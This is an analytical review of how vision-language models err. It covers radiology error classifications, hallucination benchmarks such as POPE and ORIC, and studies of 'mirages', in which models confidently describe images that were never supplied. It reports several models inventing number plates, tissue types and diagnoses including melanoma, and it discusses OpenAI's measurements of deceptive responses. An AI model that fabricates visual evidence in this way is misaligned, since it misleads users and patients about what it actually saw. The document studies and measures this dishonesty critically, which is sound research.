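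An experiment can show whether one abnormality causes readers to miss another. Researchers take a film with a real abnormality and make a copy with a simulated nodule added. If readers detect the original abnormality less often on the copy, the nodule must be the reason, because nothing else differs. Adamo and colleagues review this work and related experiments in psychology. They find the effect in many kinds of radiological examination and cite an estimate that it accounts for up to a third of certain reading errors.

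The cause is less clear than the name suggests. One theory is that radiologists stop looking once they have found something. An early test counted against it, because they spent as long on films with two abnormalities as on films with one. Later laboratory work gave it some support, because people who searched for less time after finding one target were more likely to miss another. A second theory is that finding one target primes people to look for similar ones, and a third is that it takes up attention and memory. Evidence for the third is that people who searched simple computer displays missed fewer targets if the one they had already found disappeared from the screen. Adamo and colleagues conclude that none of the three can explain all the results.

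The effect is also easy to overestimate. People tend to find the easier of two targets first, so the remaining targets are harder on average than single targets, and people would miss more of them even if finding the first had no effect. Adamo and colleagues calculated the effect in four ways from the same data. The estimates ranged from 0.93 to 1.63 standard deviations, so the effect remained after every correction, but its size depended heavily on the method.

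Kim and Mansfield's 22% figure has no such control, so it is best understood as the share of errors in which the radiologist reported one abnormality and missed another, whatever the reason. Researchers could run the added-nodule experiment on a VLM without access to its activations.

### A classification for models

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, September 2025) adapted these schemes to VLMs. Its test had 50 difficult cases, each with one image and one unambiguous diagnosis. The images were 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Four qualified radiologists, four trainees and five leading models each gave their single most specific diagnosis, and partly correct answers received half marks.

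The radiologists scored 83% and the trainees 45%. GPT-5 did best among the models with 30%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 29%, o3 with 23%, Grok-4 with 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 with 1%. When the researchers raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high, its average time per case rose from 10 to 66 seconds, but its score only rose from 25% to 26%.

Those scores are now out of date. In November 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model scored 51% on the same cases through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the API. The claim that it surpassed trainees is doubtful, however. The original RadLE paper also gives the trainees' scores by type of scan, as 57% for CT, 58% for MRI and 53% for X-rays. Weighted by the number of cases, these average 56%,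 not 45%. If the breakdown is correct, Gemini 3.0 Pro was about level with the trainees.

A larger version followed in 2026, with 200 cases and 16 models. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists in plain accuracy. But the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 on a measure that penalizes confident mistakes, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

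The 2025 classification may remain useful for longer than the scores. Radiologists and psychologists developed it by studying the models' reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards its answer. They found six kinds of error and illustrated them with examples from GPT-5.

Three of the error types are perceptual. Under-detection means missing a visible abnormality, and over-detection means confidently reporting one that the image doesn't show. In a single case, GPT-5 missed a ureterocele, a ballooning at the lower end of the tube from the kidney to the bladder, and described many cysts in two normal kidneys, which led it to diagnose polycystic kidney disease. Mislocalization means identifying an abnormality correctly but putting it in the wrong place. GPT-5 found a cyst in the middle of the chest but failed to place it in the right atrium of the heart.

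Two types of error are interpretive. In misinterpretation, the model identifies a visual pattern but draws the wrong conclusion from it. GPT-5 noticed a raised collarbone, which pointed to a dislocation where the collarbone meets the shoulder blade, but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder. In premature closure, the model settles on a diagnosis without properly considering others. When shown an image of the brain of a patient with Joubert syndrome, an inherited malformation, GPT-5 based a different diagnosis on one affected area and wrote that it needed "no further explanations".

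The sixth kind, findings-summary discordance, is a communication error. For example, GPT-5 listed signs of overinflated lungs on a chest X-ray and then called the X-ray normal.

Datta and colleagues also describe four biases that may cause these errors, but their examples of the biases are less convincing. In one scan, GPT-5 focused on an artefact in the spleen and ignored a shrunken liver and swollen veins around the gullet. To show that the artefact had distracted the model, the researchers would have needed a copy of the scan without it. In another case, the model identified two abnormal joins between bones of the foot but named only one in its answer. The instructions had asked for a single diagnosis, which may explain the omission.

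The classification puts over-detection under perception, whereas Renfrew and colleagues put over-reading under faulty reasoning. Either can be right, because a model may report kidney cysts when something in the image resembled them, or because cysts are common in the kidney scans it trained on. Making the report honest requires a different correction in each case, but the report may be worded identically in both.

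### How common is each kind?

Datta and colleagues write that perceptual errors, especially under-detection, were prevalent, but they don't publish any counts. *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (Jing, Jia and colleagues, 2025) does give counts. Its test, Neural-MedBench, has 200 tasks based on 120 neurology cases, each with brain scans, a patient history and clinical notes. Two neurologists independently classified 100 randomly chosen wrong answers by their main error and settled disagreements by discussion.

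Jing and colleagues attributed 51% of the wrong answers to reasoning failures, where the model identified the right features but drew the wrong conclusion. Perceptual failures, such as a missed lesion, accounted for 27%, visual hallucinations for 13%, and gaps in medical knowledge for 9%. They conclude that reasoning limits these models more than perception does.

That seems to be the opposite of what Datta and colleagues found, but part of the difference comes from how the two studies categorize errors. Datta and colleagues also count hallucinations as perceptual errors, which would raise the perceptual share in Neural-MedBench to 40%. The 51% for reasoning is also uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, because it is based on only 100 answers. The remaining difference may come from the cases. Datta and colleagues chose images that are enough for a diagnosis on their own, while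 many of the neurology tasks require the model to combine a scan with a history. On the most direct of these tasks, senior physicians scored only 40% and GPT-5 scored 37%. On tasks with several rounds of dialogue, GPT-5 scored 19.5% and the physicians scored 15%.

The shares also describe only the wrong answers of 2025 models. The mix will change as models improve. If a model halves its missed findings but still invents as many, hallucinations will make up a larger share of its errors.

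### What hallucination benchmarks count

Benchmarks of object hallucination in ordinary photographs cover fewer of these errors. The best-known score, CHAIR (Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018), is in its basic form the share of objects mentioned in a caption that are not in the image. POPE, from *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), consists of yes-or-no questions about whether a particular object is in the image. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses both methods and adds a score for how many of the labelled objects a description covers.

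| Kind of error | CHAIR | POPE | AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-detection | No | Only for objects it asks about | Yes |
| Over-detection | Yes | Only for objects it asks about | Yes |
| Mislocalization | No | No | Partly, by asking whether two objects touch |
| Misinterpretation | Only if the model names an absent object | No | Partly, by asking about an object's state or action |
| Premature closure | No | No | No |
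| Findings-summary discordance | No | No | No |

CHAIR is designed to count only over-detection, and much of the later work on hallucination in free descriptions uses CHAIR or a similar metric. A model can improve its CHAIR score by mentioning fewer objects. The metric can also misclassify errors. If a model calls a wolf a dog, it has detected the animal but misjudged it, yet CHAIR counts the dog as invented and does not count the wolf as missed.

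Radiology has the reverse gap. Kim and Mansfield's cases are overwhelmingly misses, and the eight categories Brady lists don't include over-reading. Each field has mostly counted the errors its material makes easy to find. A delayed diagnosis draws attention to a miss, while a list of the objects in a photograph makes it easy to check each object a caption mentions. Neither field's error counts can show whether VLMs invent more than they miss.

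### Can a reasoning trace show the cause?

Anyone can see from the text alone that GPT-5 described overinflated lungs and then called the X-ray normal, and a radiologist with the image can check whether a report invents a cyst or leaves out a tumour. But calling an error a "perceptual failure" or a "reasoning failure" is a claim about how the answer arose, and a trace supports that claim only if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

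Datta and colleagues acknowledge that they observed tendencies and did not establish mechanisms. The raters also probably classified GPT-5's errors from a summary of its reasoning, because OpenAI does not show users the full text.

A finding that is missing from a trace may still be represented in the model. Probes on other VLMs have often decoded information that the models' answers didn't use, so a model that appears to miss a finding may have detected it but not reported it.

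A finding in the trace also may not come from the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) makes this point in its title. In Neural-MedBench, the history and notes that accompany a scan may suggest or even state what it shows. A model could repeat a correct finding from the notes, draw the wrong conclusion, and have its error classified as a reasoning failure even though it had seen nothing in the scan. The 51% may therefore be too high. The two neurologists agreed well (kappa 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but this shows only that they interpreted the answers similarly.

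Asking for a trace can also change the answer, just as talking aloud changed how radiologists read images. When Shahgir and colleagues asked a model to reason step by step about shapes that have no names, it invented details about them and its accuracy fell.

A more reliable approach is to change what the model receives and see whether the error goes away. In *Lost in Perception*, Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026) gave five models physics and geometry problems with diagrams. When a model failed, they replaced the diagram with a human-written description. If the model then solved the problem, they concluded that it could do the reasoning but had misread the diagram.

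In physics, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61% of its failed problems this way, while the other four models solved 7–19%. In geometry, all five solved between 33% and 58%. So the main cause of failure depended on both the model and the subject, which a single set of error shares for all VLMs would not show.

The method has three weaknesses. Models often give different answers on different runs, so they would probably have solved some of the failed problems on a second try with the same diagram. Jaiswal and colleagues also define perception broadly enough to include identifying the physical principles in a diagram, so a human description that names the principle gives the model part of the reasoning. Most importantly, a description puts the contents of the diagram into words, the form that a language model handles best. If a model solves a failed problem when given the description, it may have failed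 to encode the diagram, or it may have encoded the diagram but been unable to use that information. Researchers would have to run probes on the same failed problems to tell which.

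## Describing images that were never supplied

If nobody supplied a diagram, the model's input contains no image tokens, so researchers don't need probes to find out whether the model encoded the diagram. The model has no visual evidence, and a confident description of the diagram is dishonest.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) defines a mirage as a description of visual input that does not exist, given without any uncertainty or acknowledgement that the image is missing. This differs from an object hallucination, in which the model did receive an image. If the model adds a fork to its description of a plate of broccoli, a reader with the picture can remove the fork and keep the rest. In a mirage, the whole description depends on the false premise that the model saw an image.

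Checking answers for accuracy won't catch a mirage that happens to be correct. For example, if a user asks how many legs the chicken in a photograph has but forgets to attach the photograph, a model can answer "two" and be right. Blank images can also produce mirages, as in Hong and Quan's trials with black pictures, though in those trials the models did have an image to report on.

### Phantom-0

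To measure how often models do this, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about images that do not exist. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including medical scans, birds, circuit diagrams and number plates. They sent each question as plain text with no further instructions, but added "Answer based on the image" to a few that could pass for general questions, such as one about the phase of the moon. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither.

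The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Averaged over the categories, they gave confident visual details more than 60% of the time, and some newer versions did so more often than their predecessors. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas number plate as "BYR 3342" and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Three models asked to name an object in the sky answered Saturn, Mars and the Moon. A user who sees only one of these replies cannot know that another model would have described something else.

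The rates are approximate. With 200 questions, sampling error alone is about 7 percentage points either way for a single model, and each category has only ten questions. The scoring also counts as a mirage any reply that neither mentions the missing image nor expresses doubt, including a confident general answer that describes no picture. But the published examples are clear mirages, and these problems are too small to account for a rate above 60%.

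The rate of mirages depends heavily on the prompt. Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with a standard instruction for evaluating VLMs, which tells the model to base its statements on the visual evidence. With this instruction, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

Models pointed out missing images more often in their chat apps than through the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers use. Adding the false line "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt removed this advantage. This version partly tests whether a model accepts a false statement about its own input. The test is still realistic because software can add such a line automatically and then fail to attach the file.

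Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a brain scan, a chest X-ray, a heart tracing (ECG), a pathology slide and an image of a skin mole, and to give a final diagnosis for each, without supplying any of the images. They ran each request 200 times with different random seeds. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most frequent answers, but diseases together were far more common. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

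This probably reflects patterns the model learned from text. People who ask for a diagnosis of a mole are often worried about it, and much writing about moles concerns cancer. The result covers one model and one form of request, so it does not show that medical mirages are always alarming. In Phantom-0, GPT-5 answered a request to interpret a chest X-ray with a report that found no acute abnormality. For a patient whose real X-ray failed to upload, such false reassurance would be more dangerous than a false alarm.

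### OpenAI's missing-image test

OpenAI had already published a much lower figure for GPT-5 in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model. OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers, and counted how many responses were deceptive. The rate was 87% for o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, and 9% for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

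Several differences between the two studies could explain why Asadi and colleagues found such high rates. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on requests with missing images and rewarded it for admitting the problem, so CharXiv without its charts resembled its training. OpenAI's 9% applies only to the reasoning version, while Asadi and colleagues also ran GPT models with reasoning turned off. CharXiv's questions about particular charts may also be harder to answer by guessing than a request to name a common houseplant. Finally, OpenAI counted deceptive responses, whereas Phantom-0 counts every response that gives no warning. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

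OpenAI's later results differ from each other as much as the two studies do. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later for GPT-5.2, splits the CharXiv test by how strictly the prompt specified the form of the answer.

| Model | Strict output rules | Lenient output rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

Some prompts told the model to output only an integer, which left no room to point out that the chart was missing. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 had put following instructions ahead of declining to answer. That explains the difference between 54% and 88.8%, but not why GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 even under lenient rules. Over the same period, the deception rate in ordinary ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. Missing images are presumably rare in that traffic, so a model can become more honest overall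 while getting worse at reporting them.

The missing-image test is less visible in OpenAI's 2026 reports. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) measures deception by having the new model regenerate the last reply in a sample of past ChatGPT conversations. It also reports on a related skill, noting that GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for missing information in health conversations. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists no missing-image test among its evaluations, and its simulation of ChatGPT traffic excludes conversations with images.

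*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a broader test that uses 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview responded honestly to 93.8% of these prompts and Claude Opus 4.7 to 91.8%. These figures are encouraging, but they don't include a separate rate for images.

### Benchmark scores without the images

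Many benchmark questions can be answered from their text alone, so a model can score well by producing mirages. Asadi and colleagues measured this by giving four models the questions from six benchmarks without the images or video frames. They define the mirage score as accuracy without the images divided by accuracy with them.

MicroVQA, for example, has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 456 of them (43.8%) correctly without the images and 61.5% correctly with them. Its mirage score is the first percentage divided by the second, or 71%. The researchers report average mirage scores of 70–80% for each model and 60–99% for each benchmark, with medical benchmarks towards the top of that range.

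These percentages are inflated because the score doesn't correct for lucky guesses. If every MicroVQA question has five options, random guessing gets 20% right, and a model that scores 61.5% with the images would have a mirage score of 33% even if the text contained no clues to the answers. Subtracting the 20% from both accuracies reduces GPT-5.1's score from 71% to 57%. The problem is worse for VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark whose test questions are all yes-or-no. A model that was right 75% of the time with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%.

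Asadi and colleagues also state that the models' accuracy without images was always greater than the amount the images added. That would put every mirage score above 50%, but their own counts for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this. On MicroVQA, the model got 32.1% right without the images and 68.8% with them, for a mirage score of 47%. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of difficult medical questions, its mirage score was 49%. The counts may come from a separate run, but the claim is too strong.

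The prompts in these tests named the benchmark and told the model to select exactly one answer, so a model that chose one was following instructions. The mirage score therefore shows how well the questions can be answered without the images, and only the mirage rate shows how readily a model describes an image it never received. Naming the benchmark also raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on the two benchmarks where the researchers checked, which suggests that the model had learned patterns specific to those benchmarks during training.

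### When models are told to guess

Benchmark developers often screen out questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks, and its accuracy was lower on all three than when they said nothing about the missing image. On one of them, MMMU-Pro, its accuracy when told to guess was lower in 23 of the 30 university subjects, higher in 5 and the same in 2.

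The researchers suggest that when the model behaves as if an image were present, it picks up hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when it is told to guess. This is possible, but the instruction to guess also asked the model to rely on its knowledge and write out its reasons, and either request could have changed its answers. The experiment also covered only one model and one wording.

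Whatever the explanation, asking a model to guess can miss questions that it would answer correctly without the image under ordinary conditions. MMMU-Pro already excluded questions that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 got 47.9% right without images, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 of the public questions and answers. On a private test set, it scored higher than all the leading VLMs in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. Its developers had released it about nine months before ReXVQA appeared, so its earlier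 training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

The small model had a large advantage over the radiologists and the leading VLMs because only it had trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind. If the correct option tends to be worded more cautiously than the wrong ones, for example, a model can learn this without knowing anything about lungs. The result is therefore little evidence of medical skill, but it shows that outscoring the radiologists on ReXVQA is not evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

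A defender of today's VLMs could argue that these results reflect weak tests rather than blind models, and for the scores, that is largely right. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images, and GPT-5.1 gained almost 18 points on MicroVQA when it received them. A model that can answer a question from the text may also be able to answer it from the picture. If two models have equally good vision, the one that knows more medicine will have a higher mirage score.

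But weak tests can't explain the replies to Phantom-0. Its questions have no right answers for a model to guess from the wording, and the model made up the number plate. Blaming the tests also undermines the case that the models can see, since much of that case rests on the same benchmarks. Tests with altered pictures, such as the chicken with three legs, give better evidence.

### Filtering the questions

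Asadi and colleagues propose to repair existing benchmarks with a procedure called B-Clean. They first run the benchmark without images on every model they are comparing, and remove each question that at least one model answered correctly. They then test the models with images on the remaining questions. An optional step, which they did not use, also removes questions that a specially trained text-only model can answer.

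Applied to three models and three benchmarks, B-Clean removed about three quarters of the questions, leaving 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro.

| Benchmark | Model | All questions, no images | All questions, with images | Remaining questions, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
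| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

The last column doesn't measure the models' true visual ability, because B-Clean also removes good questions that a model happened to guess correctly. If a question has five options and its text contains no clue, the chance that three models guessing independently all get it wrong is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. B-Clean would thus discard about half of such questions, and 58% of those with four options.

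The remaining questions are also unusually hard for these particular models. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero, because all of those answers were wrong. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is below the 20% expected from guessing randomly among five options, perhaps because the text of the remaining questions led it towards a wrong answer and seeing the images often didn't lead it to the right one.

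Asadi and colleagues accept that the cleaned scores are only good for comparing the models used in the cleaning. They emphasize that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, where GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place, by a margin of about ten questions on one and five on the other. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three. The cleaning therefore showed how much of the benchmarks can be answered without the images, but it gave little reason to revise the order of the models.

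### Can probes detect a mirage?

A model could also ignore an image it did receive and answer as if it had looked. This is harder to detect than a mirage without an image, because the answer may fit the image. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tried to detect it from the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

The labelled examples for training the probes came from running each question with and without its image. The response given with the image was labelled "mirage-like" if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said, without the image, that it could not answer or was unsure. Cases that fitted neither description were left out.

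These labels are a rough guide. If a model answers "yellow" when it is shown a photograph of a yellow banana, and gives the same answer without the photograph, the response counts as mirage-like even though the model may have used the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell from the output alone whether a response given with an image is a mirage.

A probe might also succeed by recognizing the topic or style of a question. To reduce this risk, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times and looked for cases where, for the same image, one wording produced a mirage-like response and another did not. Linear probes trained on these pairs, using the vectors passed from layer to layer, were right 57–75% of the time, where chance is 50%. A simple classifier based only on the words of the responses scored 45–67%. The probes did better in every comparison,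 though by as little as 1.3 points in one. On unpaired examples, the word classifier outperformed these probes every time.

Another kind of probe used the difference between a model's activations with and without the image, and scored 71–97% on the pairs. But the researchers had defined the labels by comparing the responses from those same two runs. If one run produces a description and the other an apology for not seeing anything, their activations will differ a great deal whatever caused the description. The high accuracy may mostly reflect how the labels were made.

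Ben-Levi and colleagues also suggest that mirages come in two kinds. In one, the model answers from clues in the text. In the other, it builds something like a false image in its activations and answers from that. If so, rewriting benchmark questions would help only with the first kind.

The researchers' evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the text seems to help least. They measured this help as log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?"), which is positive if the question makes the correct answer more probable. For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. Ovis still gave mirage-like responses to VQA-RAD questions, so they infer that it was relying on an imagined picture.

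A simpler explanation is that many VQA-RAD questions are yes-or-no, so a model can easily give the same answer twice without imagining anything. Sorting the questions from the other two benchmarks by whether a person would need the image didn't make the probes more accurate either, as it should have if it separated the two kinds. Ben-Levi and colleagues call their account a hypothesis, and testing it would require an intervention such as activation patching.

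## Separating the ability to see from the readiness to say yes

Yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture are easy to score, but the scores are hard to interpret because they depend on how readily a model says yes as well as on how well it can tell present objects from absent ones. Without using the picture at all, a model can avoid missing any object by always answering "yes", or avoid inventing any by always answering "no". Signal-detection theory separates the readiness to say yes from the ability to see. Radar researchers did much of the early work on it, and psychologists took it up in the 1950s.

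### Two distributions and a criterion

Suppose an observer reduces what it perceives to a single number, its evidence that an object is present. For a VLM, this could be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". Present objects produce more evidence than absent ones on average, but the amount varies in both cases. A coat on a hook may produce more evidence of a person than a person half hidden by a door. A graph of the evidence therefore shows two overlapping bell curves, one for absent objects and one for present ones, and no threshold separates them perfectly.

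The observer answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold k. Choose the scale so that the curve for absent objects has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume that the curve for present objects has the same width and a mean of d′. The false-alarm rate F is the share of the first curve that lies above k, and the hit rate H is the share of the second. The function z, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes k and leaves the discriminability:

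d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion c is the distance from the midpoint between the two curves to the threshold, or k − d′/2, which works out as:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A negative c means a leaning towards yes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same formulas to study when language models choose to act.

The table compares two imaginary models. F1 is the harmonic mean of the hit rate and precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right).

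| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| d′ | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| c | −0.38 | +0.38 |
| Accuracy when 50% of the objects are present | 80% | 80% |
| F1 when 50% are present | 82% | 78% |
| Share of "yes" answers when 50% are present | 60% | 40% |
| Accuracy when 5% are present | 71% | 89% |

Models A and B are equally good at telling present from absent, and they have the same accuracy on a balanced test. But if only 50 of the 1,000 objects asked about are present, A finds 45 of them and wrongly reports 285 others, while B finds 35 and wrongly reports 95. As a result, 14% of A's "yes" answers are right, compared with 27% of B's. A model that always answered "no" would be 95% accurate.

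Moving the threshold from very high to very low traces out the ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. Models A and B are two points on the same curve. The area under it is the AUC that researchers use to score probes, and under the assumptions above it equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the normal distribution function. For these two models it is 0.90. (FROC curves extend the idea to reports with any number of located findings.)

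The best criterion depends on how common the objects are and how much harm each error does. If a share p of the objects is present, the expected harm is lowest at c = ln[(1 − p)/p × (harm of a false alarm)/(harm of a miss)]/d′. With p at 5% and equal harms, the best c for models like A and B is 1.63. They would then be 95.6% accurate but miss 77% of the objects that are present. If a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best criterion is neutral (c = 0). A leaning toward yes or no is therefore not dishonest in itself, but a reader who doesn't know about it can't judge how far to trust a "yes".

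### How POPE asks its questions

Li, Du and colleagues introduced POPE as a steadier alternative to scoring captions. They took 500 photographs from COCO, where annotators had marked every object from 80 categories. For each photograph, POPE has six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not.

All three versions use the same questions about present objects but differ in how they select absent ones. The random version selects them by chance. The popular version uses the absent objects most common in the whole collection, and the adversarial version uses those that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph. For a picture of a dining table, the adversarial version might include a question about an absent fork.

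Several 2023 models could hardly tell objects that were in an image from objects that weren't. On the adversarial version of POPE, LLaVA answered "yes" 99% of the time and was 51% accurate, but its F1, POPE's main score, was 67%. A program that always answers "yes" gets the same F1, because its hit rate is 1 and its precision is 0.5.

This also weakens the evidence that POPE is steady. Li, Du and colleagues worded the question in four ways and found that LLaVA's F1 varied much less than its caption scores did. But its F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%, about what a model that always says yes would score, so it had little room to vary. Their comparison of answers with captions is more convincing. InstructBLIP, the best of the models, answered "no" about 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions.

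Accuracy has a different weakness, which appears when a test is unbalanced. If 80% of the objects are present, model A scores 86% and model B 74%, but if 5% are present, model B scores higher. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a VLM that judges whether damaged buildings are unsafe, points out that when a test contains many unsafe buildings, a model can improve its accuracy and F1 merely by becoming readier to call buildings unsafe.

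The share of "yes" answers can't replace d′ and c either, because a perfect model and one that guesses by coin toss both answer "yes" about half the time on a balanced test. But readers can calculate d′ and c from the share and the accuracy together, even if a model's developers never reported them, because on a balanced test H equals the share plus the accuracy minus ½, and F equals the share minus the accuracy plus ½.

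For InstructBLIP, d′ is 2.52 on the random version and 1.64 on the adversarial one, while c falls from −0.29 to −0.68. The model's hit rate was about 93–94% on both versions, which suggests that its threshold stayed where it was, so the change in c doesn't mean that it became readier to say yes. Likely but absent objects produce more evidence than random ones, so the curve for absent objects moved closer to the curve for present objects, which shifted the midpoint from which c is measured.

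### Errors in POPE's labels

POPE's answers include mistakes from COCO's annotations. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all the questions. They found that 9.3% of the objects labelled present in POPE were absent and 13.8% were ambiguous, such as a teddy bear labelled a bear in COCO. Only 1.7% of the objects labelled absent were present, and 4.3% were ambiguous.

These errors favour models that lean towards yes. If POPE counts a scooter as a motorcycle, a model that correctly answers "no" gets a miss, while one that says yes too readily gets a hit. The effect is clear in two sizes of the same model, which Neuhaus and Hein ranked by F1 among 17 models. The values of d′ and c below are calculated from their counts, averaged over the three versions.

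| Model | Labels | Rank by F1 | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | POPE | 1 | 93.5% | 14.4% | 2.57 | −0.23 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | POPE | 12 | 83.1% | 4.3% | 2.68 | +0.38 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | RePOPE | 10 | 99.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | −0.62 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | RePOPE | 2 | 93.4% | 3.9% | 3.27 | +0.13 |

Correcting the labels almost reversed the two models' places in the F1 ranking, but their discriminability was similar under both sets of labels. The small differences in d′ could be due to chance, and both times the model with the higher d′ had the lower F1. The rankings mostly reflected which response criterion produced a higher F1 under each set of labels.

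With current systems, errors in a benchmark's labels can outnumber the model's own mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) introduces a method that lets a model answer easy questions after a single view of the image. Under POPE's labels, 234 of these single-view answers were wrong. Under RePOPE's labels, 137 of those 234 were right, 41 were about ambiguous objects, and 56 were wrong.

### Unexpected scenes

Better labels don't make POPE harder, and many models now find more than 90% of the present objects and reject more than 90% of the absent ones. Harder benchmarks test models on objects that are present but unlikely given the rest of the scene, or absent but likely.

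In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) describe a photograph of an office containing a large train. GPT-4o reported the computer mouse but not the train. In a photograph of a baseball field, it reported a ball that wasn't there. To find such cases automatically, they gave GPT-4o only the names of the larger objects in a COCO photograph and asked whether a smaller one was there too. If GPT-4o answered "no" but the object was present, they used that object in a question. For questions about absent objects, they found the most similar other photograph and used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to pick the objects that best fitted that photograph.

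The 2026 conference version of *ORIC* includes newer models. The hit and false-alarm rates here follow from its accuracies and shares of "yes" answers.

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | POPE | 88.6% | 83.2% | 6.0% | 2.52 | +0.30 |
| GPT-5 | ORIC | 78.8% | 70.9% | 13.4% | 1.66 | +0.28 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | POPE | 88.0% | 85.7% | 9.6% | 2.37 | +0.12 |
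| Qwen3-VL-8B | ORIC | 79.6% | 74.6% | 15.3% | 1.68 | +0.18 |

Both models lost about a third of their discriminability, while their criteria barely changed. Unexpected objects were harder to find and likely but absent ones were harder to reject, so each curve moved toward the other. When the researchers used one kind of difficult question at a time, GPT-5's hit rate fell by 9.6 points for unexpected objects, and its false-alarm rate rose by 11.7 points for likely but absent ones.

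Part of the loss could come from object size, since 45% of the objects in ORIC are small, compared with 28% in POPE. But the hit rate also fell for large objects in the four models that Li, Ling and colleagues checked. InternVL3-9B found 96% of the large objects in POPE and 86% of those in ORIC. Label errors are harder to rule out, because the researchers found them in only 2% of 300 questions, which is surprisingly few for labels from the same collection as POPE's.

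ORIC also includes real counterparts of models A and B. Molmo-7B and Kimi-VL had similar accuracy, at 74% and 72%, but Molmo-7B reported 93% of the objects that were present and 46% of those that were absent, while Kimi-VL reported 57% and 12%.

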